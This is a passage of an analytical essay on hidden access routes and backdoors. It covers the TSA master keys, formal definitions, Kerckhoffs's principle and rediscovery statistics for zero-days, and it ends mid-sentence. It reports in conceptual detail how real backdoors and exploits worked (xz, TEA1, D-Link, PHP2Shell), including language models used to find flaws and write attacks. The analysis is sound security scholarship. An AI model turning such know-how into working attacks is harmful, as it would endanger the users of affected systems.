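# Hidden control mechanisms as weapons, and the dual-use problem of exploits

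## What a hidden access route is, and the argument against it

A hidden access route is a way to enter or control a system that the people who rely on the system do not know about. Manufacturers, programmers and intruders have put such routes into home routers, security cameras, video recorders and widely shared open-source software, for reasons ranging from convenient repair to espionage. Most security specialists object to them even when the builder means well, because anyone who knows about a route can use it. Their argument has several premises, some much better supported by evidence than others.

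Suitcase locks illustrate most of the argument. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air travellers and their bags, wanted to inspect locked luggage without cutting the locks. From 2003, travellers could buy approved locks that the owner opens as usual and an inspector opens with a master key. In November 2014 the Washington Post ran a story about airport baggage, and Consumerist's *Leaked Photo Leads To 3-D Printed Copies Of TSA's Master Keys* (2015) describes the photograph published with it, which showed a set of seven master keys. Nobody seems to have noticed for most of a year. Then, in August 2015, members of a lockpicking forum began sharing the photograph, since anyone can copy a key from the pattern of its teeth alone.

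The Intercept (2015) reported that anonymous hackers then found sharper images in a 2008 guide to the keys on the website of Travel Sentry, the organisation that sets the standard for the locks. A security researcher, Steven Knuchel, turned the images into files for a 3D printer, and several people showed that copies in cheap plastic worked. The Intercept had at first reported a break-in at Travel Sentry's internal website, but it corrected the story, as no break-in had been needed. Laughlin (2019), in *How thieves can unlock your luggage using 3D-printed copies*, reported a test by the consumer organisation Which? in which a printed key could still potentially open almost any such lock.

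### The terms

An *access route* is any means of entering or commanding a system, whether or not the builder intended it or the users know of it. A *control mechanism* is an access route that lets someone stop, steer or override the system, such as the red stop button on a machine tool. A *vulnerability* is a property of a system that lets someone do what its security rules forbid, and an *exploit* is working code or a procedure that uses one. In the luggage case, the vulnerability is that one set of key shapes opens everybody's lock, and Knuchel's printer files are most of an exploit.

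A *patch* is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability for which the maker has no fix yet, usually because it does not know of the flaw. A *backdoor* is an access route that someone deliberately builds to bypass the normal checks and hides from the system's users. The luggage lock is a borderline backdoor, because buyers knew that inspectors could open it and only the shape of the key was secret. The computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver, quoted in Schneier's *TSA Master Keys* (2015), called it a "disclosed backdoor".

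### Telling a backdoor from its neighbours

People use the word backdoor loosely, and Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, set out to give it a rigorous definition. For them a backdoor is an intentional construct that compromises the expected security of a system by opening up functions or information that should need special rights. It has four parts:

- an input source, such as a network connection;
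- a trigger, meaning the particular input that sets off the hidden behaviour, together with the check that looks for it;
- a payload, the steps that lead on from the trigger;
- a privileged state, in which the intruder holds rights that he should not have.

Take away any one of the four and the backdoor no longer works.

One of their examples is a D-Link home router. Its settings page let a visitor in without a password if the identification sent by the visitor's web browser matched a fixed string of characters. Read backwards, most of the string spells "edit by 04882 joel backdoor". The input source is the network connection, the trigger is the string, the payload is a single step past the password check, and the privileged state is that of a logged-in user.

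Thomas and Francillon distinguish a hidden access route from things that resemble it by comparing four views of the same system: the one the developer has in mind, the system as it actually exists, the one the user expects, and the one an analyst pieces together by taking the system apart. They check which of these views contain the suspicious element.

| Construct | In the developer's plan | In the actual system | In the user's expectation |
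|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoor | yes | yes | no |
| Deniable backdoor | nobody can tell | yes | no |
| Accidental vulnerability | no | yes | no |
| Standard privileged access | yes | yes | yes |

The last row covers the open off switch and the documented maintenance interface. The developer planned both, and the users know they exist. They can still be dangerous if the developer guards them badly, but they aren't hidden. An accidental bug is just as easy to classify, at least in principle, because nobody planned it.

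A forgotten test account is harder to classify. A developer adds a login for testing and forgets to remove it before the product ships. Thomas and Francillon report that manufacturers often give this explanation, and sometimes it looks plausible. For example, a router made by Quanta opened a command line with full rights to anyone who sent it the letters HELODBG, and programmers commonly abbreviate "debug" as DBG. They still classify it as intentional because somebody wrote the check on purpose, but that leaves open whether anybody meant the check to reach customers. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposes a rival test based on intent, consent and access, and a mechanism must meet all three criteria to count.

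Intent is hardest to establish when the access route is itself a bug. Suppose a program copies a visitor's input into a space in memory that is too small for it. The excess overwrites adjacent memory, and a skilled attacker can choose the excess so that the program runs the attacker's instructions. Programmers often make this mistake, known as a buffer overflow, by accident, and a programmer who makes it on purpose produces the same code. Thomas and Francillon conclude that, on technical grounds alone, a deniable backdoor is indistinguishable from an accidental vulnerability.

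They discuss a demonstration by two other researchers, Andriesse and Bos, who altered the web server Nginx. Two variables in the altered program never receive a starting value, so they hold data left over from an earlier step, which a visitor can control by sending a specially malformed request. The program then jumps to code that the researchers scattered through the file in fragments, which look like harmless instructions unless the processor starts reading them at an unusual position. The missing starting values could pass for a careless mistake, but the fragments, if anyone found them, would be hard to explain that way.

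Evidence of intent therefore has to come largely from outside the code. Investigators can check a log to see who made a change, which exposed an attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel in 2003, or compare two versions and ask whether the change had a legitimate reason. Thomas and Francillon concede that these methods rely on human judgement and prove nothing conclusively. All eleven real-world backdoors in their survey were explicit and so not deniable. That is probably not reassuring, because a well-made deniable backdoor would appear in public records as an ordinary bug.

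A 2025 dispute shows that a function can be dangerous whether or not it is called a backdoor. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported a backdoor in the built-in software of a patient monitor that hospitals use to follow heart rate and blood pressure. According to the public vulnerability record in GCVE (2025), when someone tries to update the device from its menu, the monitor bypasses its own network settings and tries to connect to a fixed internet address, from which an attacker might overwrite its files. The security firm Claroty disagreed with the term "backdoor". Cyber Daily reported its researchers' argument that the function was not hidden, because the operating manual mentions the address and explains that it belongs to a central management system. SecurityWeek summarised the result in its headline, *Contec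 Patient Monitors Not Malicious, but Still Pose Big Risk to Healthcare*. Both sides described the same behaviour and thought it dangerous, but they disagreed about what the maker had intended and whether users knew.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic warning against relying on a hidden design predates computers. Kerckhoffs (1883), in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a military cipher. The famous one is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. By secrecy he meant the secrecy of the apparatus, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. The key stays secret, and another of his requirements is that the correspondents can change it at will. He argued that if too many people hold a secret apparatus, any engagement in which one of them takes part may expose it, even if no clerk takes a bribe.

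According to the modern wording in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. Petitcolas also gives a version for security systems in general, which holds that any secret is a place where the system can break, so secrets should be few and easy to replace.

The mathematician Claude Shannon formalized the idea in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which treats a cipher as a family of reversible transformations T₁, …, Tₘ. The key i selects one, which turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. Shannon assumes the enemy knows the whole family and the probability of each key, and lacks only the value of i. He defended this assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect an adversary to discover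 the system eventually.

Shannon notes that if the family contains only one transformation, there is no secrecy, because anyone who knows the transformation can reverse it. A password that a manufacturer writes into every unit of a product comes close to this case. The owner cannot change it, and anyone who takes one unit apart may be able to read it. For practical purposes, the password is part of the design rather than a key, and one has to assume the enemy knows the design.

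The luggage locks failed for a different reason. Their security relied on a secret master key, not on secrecy about how the lock worked, but changing that key means replacing every lock that travellers already own. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that readers of Kerckhoffs often forget the clause about changing keys. Kerckhoffs himself called the freedom to change keys essential, but also a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on in a long campaign.

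Secrecy can still help under Kerckhoffs's principle, though people often reduce the principle to the slogan "no security through obscurity" and take it to mean that secrecy never helps. Petitcolas explains that the method need not be public; the designer only has to treat it as public while creating it. Patel (2005), in *Security through obscurity*, is likewise concerned with security that rests solely on obscurity. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asked how the slogan could coexist with the military's equally confident "loose lips sink ships", and concluded that both are often wrong. The CITP blog post *Security by Obscurity* gives his criterion: secrecy does little when an attacker can easily probe the system to learn how it works, and makes more sense when probing is impossible, difficult or pointless.

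Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, is less charitable and holds that secrecy usually contributes only to a false sense of security. For hidden routes in mass-market products, the two positions lead to much the same conclusion, because anyone can buy a router or a suitcase lock, open it at home and test it as often as they like without being noticed. A hidden feature in a single fenced-off installation, however, may stay useful for a long time.

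### The argument in four premises

The case against hidden routes, set out in full, runs like this:

1. A system responds to the input it receives, not to the intention behind it.
2. What someone conceals may become known to others.
3. A built-in route gives large powers and exists in every copy of the product.
4. People who do not know of the route cannot defend against it, and its holder cannot have it repaired without losing it.

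This premise comes close to describing how machines work. Thomas and Francillon model a system as a finite state machine, with a set of states S, a set of conditions Σ, and a function δ: S × Σ → S that determines the next state from the current state and the condition that holds. The motive of whoever supplied the input is not an argument of the function, so a lock opens for a thief with the right piece of plastic just as it does for an inspector.

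A system can require proof of identity, but the proof is itself an input, and anyone who can produce the same input passes the check. The dispute is therefore about how hard that input is to produce. A fixed string stored in the program is easy to copy, but only the holder of a private key can compute a valid cryptographic signature. Backdoors locked with such keys are the most serious challenge to inferring the conclusion directly from this premise.

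**Concealment.** The premise that a secret may get out is trivially true, but policy depends on how often secrets get out and how fast. If, for illustration, there is a 5% chance each year that some outsider learns about a route, independently of other years, the chance that someone has learned of it after ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At 0.5% a year, it is about 5%. The argument can therefore look decisive or rather thin depending on this yearly rate, which can't be worked out by logic alone. Researchers try to measure part of it by studying rediscovery, the independent finding of the same vulnerability by a second party. Histories of particular leaks cover another part. The luggage keys, for example, got out through a newspaper photograph and an organisation's own guide, and an estimate based on attackers' skill would have missed both.

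**Power and scale.** A hidden access route is usually built to be useful, whereas an accidental bug may let an attacker do only something minor, such as crash a program. In nine of the eleven real-world backdoors that Thomas and Francillon describe, the trigger gave the intruder administrator rights, a command line or the ability to run commands of their choice. In the other two, it let the intruder in as a legitimate user. One of the nine was in routers from several makers, including Netgear, Cisco and Belkin. Shared software spreads a backdoor further still. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors automatically, lists confirmed attacks that put backdoors into open-source projects such as PHP and xz, which many other products build on.

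This premise is a generalisation, though, and has exceptions. Researchers are more likely to write up a dramatic backdoor than a weak one, and a careful builder can make a route narrow, so that it stops a device without exposing its data. Judging how far the premise holds for routes with legal safeguards requires looking at access systems that authorities have actually used, and at remote switches in vehicles, machines and AI systems.

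**Ignorance and repair.** This premise has two separable parts, the users' ignorance of the route and the holder's reluctance to have it repaired. Users who don't know about a route can't switch it off, watch it or choose another product. Publicly known routes don't have this problem. A traveller who knows that strangers may have the master key to a luggage lock can keep the camera in hand luggage. A holder who relies on a route and begins to fear that others have found it will want to shut them out, but a patch closes it for everyone. The holder can sometimes protect their own machines quietly, but protecting the public's machines requires telling the maker and losing the route. Intelligence agencies and police forces that keep zero-days face the same choice even though they didn't create the flaws, so the evidence on exploits and the disclosure of flaws bears on this premise more than the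 evidence on backdoors does.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People use the argument against hidden access routes to support two different conclusions. The weaker is that such a route makes a system less secure from the day someone builds it, and the stronger is that no benefit can justify it.

Let P be the chance that an outsider learns of the route during the product's life, and H the harm that follows if one does. The expected harm is P × H. The weak conclusion is that this is greater than zero, and the four premises are enough to support it. The risk, and so the expected harm, begins when the route is built, even if no outsider ever finds it. The strong conclusion is that the expected harm exceeds the benefit, however large the benefit is. The premises don't support this unless we add that P or H is always large, that every benefit is available by some safer means, or that a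 builder has no right to impose this kind of risk on people who never agreed to it.

The word "vulnerability" can blur the difference between a hidden route and an accidental flaw. Thomas and Francillon reserve it for accidents, whereas the vulnerability record for the Contec monitor lists "hidden functionality" under the same heading as any bug. A manufacturer might object that its own security rules permit the route. The best answer is that a backdoor is defined by reference to the *expected* security of the system, and therefore to the security its users think they have. On that reading, a hidden route is a vulnerability whatever the builder intended. Classifying it this way establishes that it does some harm, but doesn't measure how much.

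People drew both conclusions from the luggage keys. The Intercept gave the weak one, writing that most security experts believe backdoors for law enforcement "inevitably" make systems less secure. Knuchel went further and said that security with backdoors "is not security and inevitably exposes everyone". The TSA answered that the locks were "peace of mind" devices outside its aviation security regime, and that copied keys did not make bags less secure while they were under its control. The agency had earlier told travellers that the locks would stop anyone taking things out of their bags. Its answer was still partly right about the harms and benefits. Inspectors kept their convenience, screening went on as before, and whatever harm there was fell on travellers. That harm may have been small. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, said he sometimes picked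 his own TSA lock because that was quicker than looking for the key.

So the luggage case supports the weak conclusion but gives very little support to the strong one, because the lock was poor and protected only holiday clothes. A fair test of the strong conclusion needs a system that protects something important and an access route that its holder has a serious reason to want. Exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities to read protected data under legal authorisation, meets both conditions. Weaver thought at the time that the luggage lock was "similar in spirit" to what the director of the FBI was asking of the companies that make encrypted phones.

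## How a hidden route becomes known to others

Most of the case against a hidden route rests on the chance that outsiders will learn of it while the product is still in use. Some take the product apart, some notice odd behaviour by accident, and some look for flaws and find one that somebody else is already keeping secret. Others learn of hidden routes because someone steals or sells the information. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2016 and 2017, and Peter Williams, a former executive at the defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling exploits to a Russian broker.

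### Taking the product apart

TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, ambulance services, railways and power companies use in many countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which issued it in the 1990s, gave the encryption algorithms only to parties that signed a confidentiality agreement. Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels of the Dutch firm Midnight Blue used flaws in a Motorola radio's software to run their own code on the radio and read the algorithms out of the protected part of its chip. In July 2023 they announced that one of the ciphers, TEA1, shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits before encrypting anything.

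A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an eavesdropper who knows the algorithm can try them all. A 32-bit key has about 4.3 billion possible values, which an ordinary laptop can try in about a minute. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take more than 500 million years. ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and said that export controls had determined the cipher's strength, but buyers had no public way of learning how weak it was.

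In August 2025 the same team reported on a second layer of encryption, which some TETRA users add because they don't trust the first. One version cut a 128-bit key down to 56 bits. A 56-bit key is much harder to break than a 32-bit one, but if we assume the laptop speed given earlier, a thousand such machines would need about 12 days.

The weakness in TEA1 existed for more than twenty years before anyone published it, but it may not have stayed secret that long. An outsider could have found it earlier without publishing it. A foreign intelligence service that found it in 2005, for example, would have had every reason to say nothing and go on listening.

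### A login that took half a second too long

The xz backdoor came to light by luck. xz is a free compression program that most Linux systems include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan did useful work for the project for more than two years, became one of its maintainers, and released a backdoored version in February 2024. On some systems, SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, loads part of xz. The backdoor's owner could have used this to run commands on such a server without logging in.

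Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the xz backdoor by accident. While measuring the speed of his own software, he noticed that SSH logins on his test machine used too much processing power and took about half a second longer than they should have. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first backdoored release and before most major Linux distributions had shipped it to ordinary users.

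Freund's discovery is poor evidence that open-source software catches its own backdoors, though people sometimes cite it as proof. A slightly faster backdoor might have escaped his attention, and nobody knows how many others have gone unnoticed. Finding the route also didn't let Freund use it, because it accepted only commands signed with a private key that its builder held (the next section discusses how much such a lock helps). An outsider who learns that a route exists may therefore still be unable to use it, although the TEA1 researchers learned both that their route existed and how to use it.

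### Counting rediscoveries

Rediscovery is the only kind of loss that researchers have tried to measure systematically. Heartbleed, a flaw that let strangers read the memory of servers using the encryption library OpenSSL, had existed for years when Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found it within days of each other in 2014 (Herr, Schneier and Morris, *Taking Stock*, 2017). Calculating how often such rediscovery happens also requires knowing how many flaws only one party found. Two studies published in 2017 obtained that number in very different ways.

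For the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on a private stock of zero-days, which outsiders hardly ever see. Their data ran from 2002 to 2016 and covered more than 200 exploits. Over half of the underlying flaws were still unknown to the public when the data ended. They treated the flaws roughly as an actuary treats insured lives, counting a flaw as born when the private researchers found it and dead when it became public.

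The mean life was 6.9 years, with a plausible range from 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Exploits bought from other parties lasted only 1.4 years on average. The type of flaw, the platform and the openness of the source code did not clearly predict a long life, though Ablon and Bogart add that too few flaws may have reached the end of their lives to detect a difference.

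To measure rediscovery, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* divided its fourteen years of data into intervals and calculated the share of the stock that outsiders had found and disclosed in each. It assumed that the holder discards dead flaws between intervals. The median share was 0.87% for 90-day intervals and 5.76% for one-year intervals, which is the source of the much-quoted 5.7%. When the whole period was treated as a single interval, the share was 40%.

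Herr and colleagues instead counted duplicate reports in public records. When two people report the same flaw to a software maker, the maker's bug tracker usually marks the second report as a duplicate. The first version of the paper, from July 2017, used more than 4,300 flaws and concluded that two or more parties independently find 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. The October revision used about 2,600 flaws and gave a rate of 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

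The figures fell mainly because the first version had relied on the duplicate labels in the Chrome database. Many of those labels came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The revision checked the Chrome records by hand and counted a duplicate only where two different parties had found the flaw. It also removed a thought experiment that had applied the numbers to intelligence agencies.

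### Why the two figures differ

Ablon and Bogart estimated a 5.7% chance that a flaw in one particular secret stock turns up in public within a year. The 12.7% is the share of *reported* flaws that a second party also reported, over however long the flaw stayed open, so it isn't a yearly rate. It would be a mistake to average the two figures or treat them as rival estimates of one quantity.

People who report flaws to bug trackers often compete for the same cash rewards on the same few products, sometimes with the same automated tools, which should produce many duplicates. But rediscovery ends once the maker ships a fix, so a flaw that stays open for two months can be rediscovered only during those two months. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. A flaw in an intelligence agency's collection may stay open for years, which gives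 others more time to find it.

Both methods also miss the finders who matter most, those who keep their discoveries secret. If a hostile agency had found half of the flaws in the RAND stock and kept them to itself, the 5.7% would not have changed. Ablon and Bogart wanted data on adversaries' holdings but couldn't get any. The Shadow Brokers' leak gives a limited idea of what such a comparison might look like. Somebody else had already found one of five serious flaws in it, or 20%, and the maker had patched that flaw. Herr and colleagues warn against relying on this figure because nobody outside the NSA knows what fraction of its stock the five represent.

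The sharpest criticism of the RAND study came from Risk Based Security, a firm that compiled a large database of flaws and whose critique Flashpoint now publishes. The firm objects mainly that the dataset is closed, so nobody can validate the results. The owner of the stock of exploits remains anonymous, and 20 to 30 exploits were removed before the analysis because they were operationally sensitive. Those were presumably in active use, and a sample without them may not represent the stock. The firm also points out that a proper measurement needs the date each party found the flaw, but the only date available for the second finder is usually when the flaw was reported to the maker.

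A longer interval ought to give a higher rediscovery rate, so the study's critics are wrong to think it loses credibility because its rate runs from under 1% to 40% depending on the interval. They made a stronger argument by building a rival dataset from the credits in Microsoft's security bulletins, largely to show how much the choice of data affects the answer. They found one flaw credited to nine different researchers.

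Flashpoint also cites figures from the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, where a second person reported the most severe flaws 16.9% of the time, and those in the next two grades 28.1% and 25.8% of the time. This is some reason to think that fewer people independently find difficult, valuable flaws, and so that a low figure for the RAND stock isn't absurd. But it doesn't justify applying 5.7% to everything, since a password written into a home router is much easier to find than most of what a professional exploit developer would keep.

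### What a yearly rate adds up to

The earlier example used a 5% yearly chance over ten years. In general, if the chance of losing the secret is r each year, the chance of losing it within t years is 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ. At 5.7% a year, that is about 34% over seven years.

The same formula applies to a collection. If an agency holds n flaws, the chance that outsiders find at least one of them within a year is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With a hundred flaws at 5.7%, that chance is 99.7%, even though any single flaw will probably stay undiscovered that year.

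| Yearly chance | One flaw, 3 years | One flaw, 7 years | At least one of 10, 1 year | At least one of 100, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 16% | 34% | 44% | 99.7% |
| 13.5% | 35% | 64% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 49% | 79% | 89% | over 99.9% |

The top row uses the RAND rediscovery rate, and the bottom row uses the high end of what Herr and colleagues first claimed. The middle row uses the yearly loss implied by RAND's mean life of 6.9 years, which is 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5%. A constant loss of 5.7% a year would give a mean life of about 17 years, so the RAND figures don't seem to match.

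Part of the gap may arise because the survival figures count a flaw's life as over whenever it becomes public, even if its own finder published it, while the 5.7% covers only discovery by outsiders. The 5.7% is also a median of yearly rates that varied widely (standard deviation 6.8 percentage points), so an unusually bad year barely affects it. The survival figures are probably the better guide to how long a secret will stay useful. A quarter of the stock was gone in eighteen months, compared with the roughly one-twelfth that would have been lost at a steady 5.7% a year.

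This arithmetic assumes independence in two senses. One is that a flaw's survival this year has no bearing on its chance of discovery next year, which is false if some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a tenth of the flaws in a stock have a 48% chance of discovery each year and the rest have a 1% chance. The average in the first year is still 5.7%, but after seven years outsiders have found only 16% of the stock rather than 34%, because they found the easy flaws early and the hard ones remain. The RAND data fit this pattern to some extent, since the flaws that died tended to die quickly, often within the first year. An old secret may therefore be safer than the formula suggests.

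The other assumption is that flaws are lost independently. Theft breaks it, because a thief who copies the whole collection can take them all at once. If the hundred flaws were always lost together, the chance of losing any in a year would be 5.7% instead of 99.7%, but any loss would include all of them. The expected number lost per year is 5.7 in either case. A new search method that works on many kinds of software also breaks the assumption, because it raises the yearly chance of loss for all the flaws at the same time.

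### AI bug-finding in 2026

Such a method arrived with language models that can read source code, suggest a possible flaw, write an attack and test whether it works. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (June 2026) reported on the first week of a project in which the security firm used OpenAI's models to search important open-source software. The firm's engineers found hundreds of bugs. By then they had filed 51 issues and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects, and many more findings were still confidential. The models also produce plausible false alarms, so someone has to check every finding, and the firm described the maintainers as already stretched.

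The most dramatic example so far is PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language usually estimated to run about 70% of websites. When PHP runs out of memory while answering a request, it abandons the work and jumps to its clean-up routine. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains that the jump can leave behind half-built data, which the clean-up routine then treats as complete. An attacker who gets the right bytes into the unfinished part can make the server run commands. In the second flaw, information from one request remains after the memory that held it is released, and a later request picks it up. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that a working exploit needed only one request from a visitor who hadn't logged in.

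At least two teams found these flaws within weeks of each other. OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* gives both timelines. Ryan Austin, of the security firm Calif, found several lines of attack on 1 August 2026, and Calif reported the first flaw to the PHP project on 11 August. Wiz, a security company that Google owns, found its first flaw on 19 August and reported it on 24 August. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces a Wiz timeline with the same dates for Wiz. Almost every version of PHP since 5.4, which is more than ten years old, contains at least one of the flaws, but as far as anyone knows, nobody had exploited them before the two teams found them.

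Calif and Wiz both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own. Some accounts credit the two discoveries to different AI models, which makes the coincidence sound stronger. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, relaying a report in WIRED, lists OpenAI as a further independent finder, but OpenAI is harder to count because Calif was working in OpenAI's own programme at the time. The claim that Calif and Wiz worked independently rests on the two companies' own accounts, though there is no sign that either is wrong. In those accounts, two teams using the same powerful tool made the same discovery, and the simple formula leaves out this kind of correlation.

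Two parties found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, long before such tools existed, so near-simultaneous discovery isn't new. The history of the PHP flaws better illustrates what has changed. Tom's Hardware reported, citing the PHP Foundation's post-mortem, that PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying weakness since 2024. They hadn't thought it urgent and had debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz told WIRED that it went unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one".

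The yearly chance r combines the chance that an outsider notices the weakness with the chance that an outsider who has noticed it can turn it into a working exploit. Outsiders had already noticed the PHP weakness, but the chance of their turning it into a working exploit was close to zero until the models raised it. Wiz claims that one researcher did in a week what would have taken a large team months. This matters for hidden routes that relied on being tedious to use rather than on being invisible.

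People still did much of the work. The consultant Daniel Card, quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, said that a human chose where to look and built on a similar bug from 2004. Austin cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". But he also said that he had used no special models and nothing beyond other people's reach. If that is right, outsiders with a similar idea could have done the same.

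Amazon runs decoy servers that record attacks, and one of them logged an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the patch. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes Amazon's statement that it is unclear how the attacker had acquired the information. Somebody may have leaked it, or the attacker may have found the flaws independently. Until that is settled, nobody can count the case as a rediscovery, and the same uncertainty must apply to many attacks that draw less attention.

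None of this gives a new value for r. Reporters write about PHP2Shell because two teams found it and it affected most of the web, and nobody writes about the many flaws that only one team found. To update the 2017 measurements, researchers could count the duplicates among the findings of several AI-assisted searches of the same software and divide by the total number of findings. If the RAND yearly rate became a monthly one, the chance of losing a given secret within a year would be 1 − 0.943¹², or about 51%.

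The increase might not last. Jake Williams, of the firm Hunter Strategy, expects more long-lived bugs to surface but told WIRED that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". If defenders use the same tools to remove the easy flaws, the remaining ones will be harder to find, and their r could fall again. That would help the public somewhat, but it would do very little for the holder of an existing secret, who loses it whether the finder uses the flaw in an attack or has it repaired.

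A hidden route can also become known without causing much harm. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported millions of attack attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the attack is harder on a live site than in a demonstration. An attacker who wants full control has to know the exact version and build of PHP on the server. In the expected harm P × H, P had reached 1 for the PHP flaws, but as far as anyone could tell by then, H was smaller than people feared in October.

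### When a rumour is enough

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, described an incident that may matter more for hidden routes than PHP2Shell does. Developers of OCaml software had shared a patch for a security flaw so that colleagues could discuss it before release. Within about ten minutes, according to Willison's summary, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving probes for that type of flaw. The probes were web requests containing a disguised instruction to go outside the site's public folder and reach the rest of the disk. Madhavapeddy inferred that automated programs were monitoring public code repositories.

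A patch shows an attacker where to look, but an attacker may not need to see it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as saying that he could have his own AI agents find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could have been using it well before the public fix was available. This is one person's account of his own experiment, and he knows OCaml far better than most attackers do, so it doesn't show that a rumour about any program would be enough. Still, the agents did the searching, and they worked from only a rough description of the flaw.

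According to *PHP2Shell*, an analysis by Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, the catalogue numbers of the two flaws began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, without technical details. The first scanning tool named after the flaws appeared in Fastly's records at 03:59 the next morning, ten hours before the official release of the patch. By the time of the release, more than 100 internet addresses had used such tools.

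In the meantime, Calif had published a video of its exploit by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread. Confidential advice to a few infrastructure companies may have leaked as well. Fastly first saw a tool with the PHP2Shell name about 13 hours after the catalogue numbers got out and about eight hours after the video. The company declines to guess what prompted any of these tools. About a third of their traffic through midday on 22 October was self-described as defensive, such as checks on whether a site had the patch. The leak of the catalogue numbers is therefore weak evidence that the numbers alone led anybody to the flaws.

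Even without these cases, there is reason to expect that knowing a route exists helps a searcher, who has to decide where to spend effort and when to give up. Let p be the chance that a particular program contains a usable route, s the chance that a search finds the route if it exists, V the value of finding it and C the cost of the search. The search is worthwhile when p × s × V exceeds C. A credible rumour that the route exists raises p from a small number to nearly 1. It also gives the searcher a reason to continue after fifty failures, when someone without the rumour would reasonably conclude that there was nothing to find.

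Cheaper searching makes a rumour less valuable, because blind searches become worthwhile too. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes a researcher who spent $25 using an OpenAI model to find a way of taking over WordPress sites. At those prices, searching would break even at one success in 20,000 attempts. The real break-even rate is higher, since $25 leaves out the researcher's time and skill, and $500,000 is the price of a particularly desirable exploit. Still, two other teams, one of them Calif, reproduced the whole attack over the weekend after the fix came out, before Searchlight Cyber had published its method.

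To get the full benefit of secrecy, the holder of a hidden route must keep others from suspecting that it exists, as well as conceal how it works. Someone who plants a backdoor in secret can at least try to avoid suspicion. But a government that passes a law requiring manufacturers to build a route tells every capable searcher that it exists, which products contain it, and roughly what it does.

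## Can a route be locked so that only its owner can use it?

A government that orders manufacturers to build a route can't keep the route secret, but it can try to lock it. If the route opens only to someone who holds a secret key, outsiders may know exactly how it works without being able to use it.

A lock that only the owner can open is the best objection to the premise that a system responds to its input and not to the intention behind it. The premise stays true, but if only one party can produce the right input, the system in effect serves that party alone. The xz backdoor had such a lock, so Andres Freund could study the backdoor but not use it. Its design also satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle.

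### Nobody but us

American intelligence officials describe a weakness as NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", when they judge that they can use it and that no adversary can. Buchanan, in *Nobody But Us*, explains that they came to need the idea because countries now share the same technology. In the Second World War the Germans enciphered messages with one machine, Enigma, and the Americans with another, SIGABA, so breaking Enigma did not make American messages less secure. Now everybody uses the same operating systems and phones, and a flaw that the US leaves open in order to spy on a foreign army is often open in American offices too. The NOBUS policy is to close the easy ways in for everyone and keep open the ones that only the US can use.

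Sometimes the owner's advantage is money. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, gave the example of a flaw that takes "four acres of Cray" supercomputers to exploit, and thought the agency had no ethical duty to get such a flaw patched. Buchanan proposes Diffie-Hellman as an example. Two computers use this method to agree on a secret key over an open line, and many products use the same large prime number for it. By one estimate, a machine costing several hundred million dollars could break one such prime a year, and breaking the first would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections that link offices and remote workers. But other governments can also spend several hundred million dollars, and as Buchanan points out, foreign agencies don't publish how much computing power they have. Computing also gets cheaper, so this advantage tends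 not to last.

A secret key is a sounder basis, since it doesn't depend on staying richer than everyone else. It keeps a route exclusive only if all of the following hold for as long as the route exists:

- nobody can work out the key by studying the product or watching the route in use;
- nobody steals the key;
- nobody changes the lock;
- nobody forces or persuades the owner to open it for them.

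Mathematics can secure the first of these. Theft, replacement and coercion depend on staff, buildings, software updates and courts.

The clearest defence of NOBUS that I would set against the sceptics comes from 

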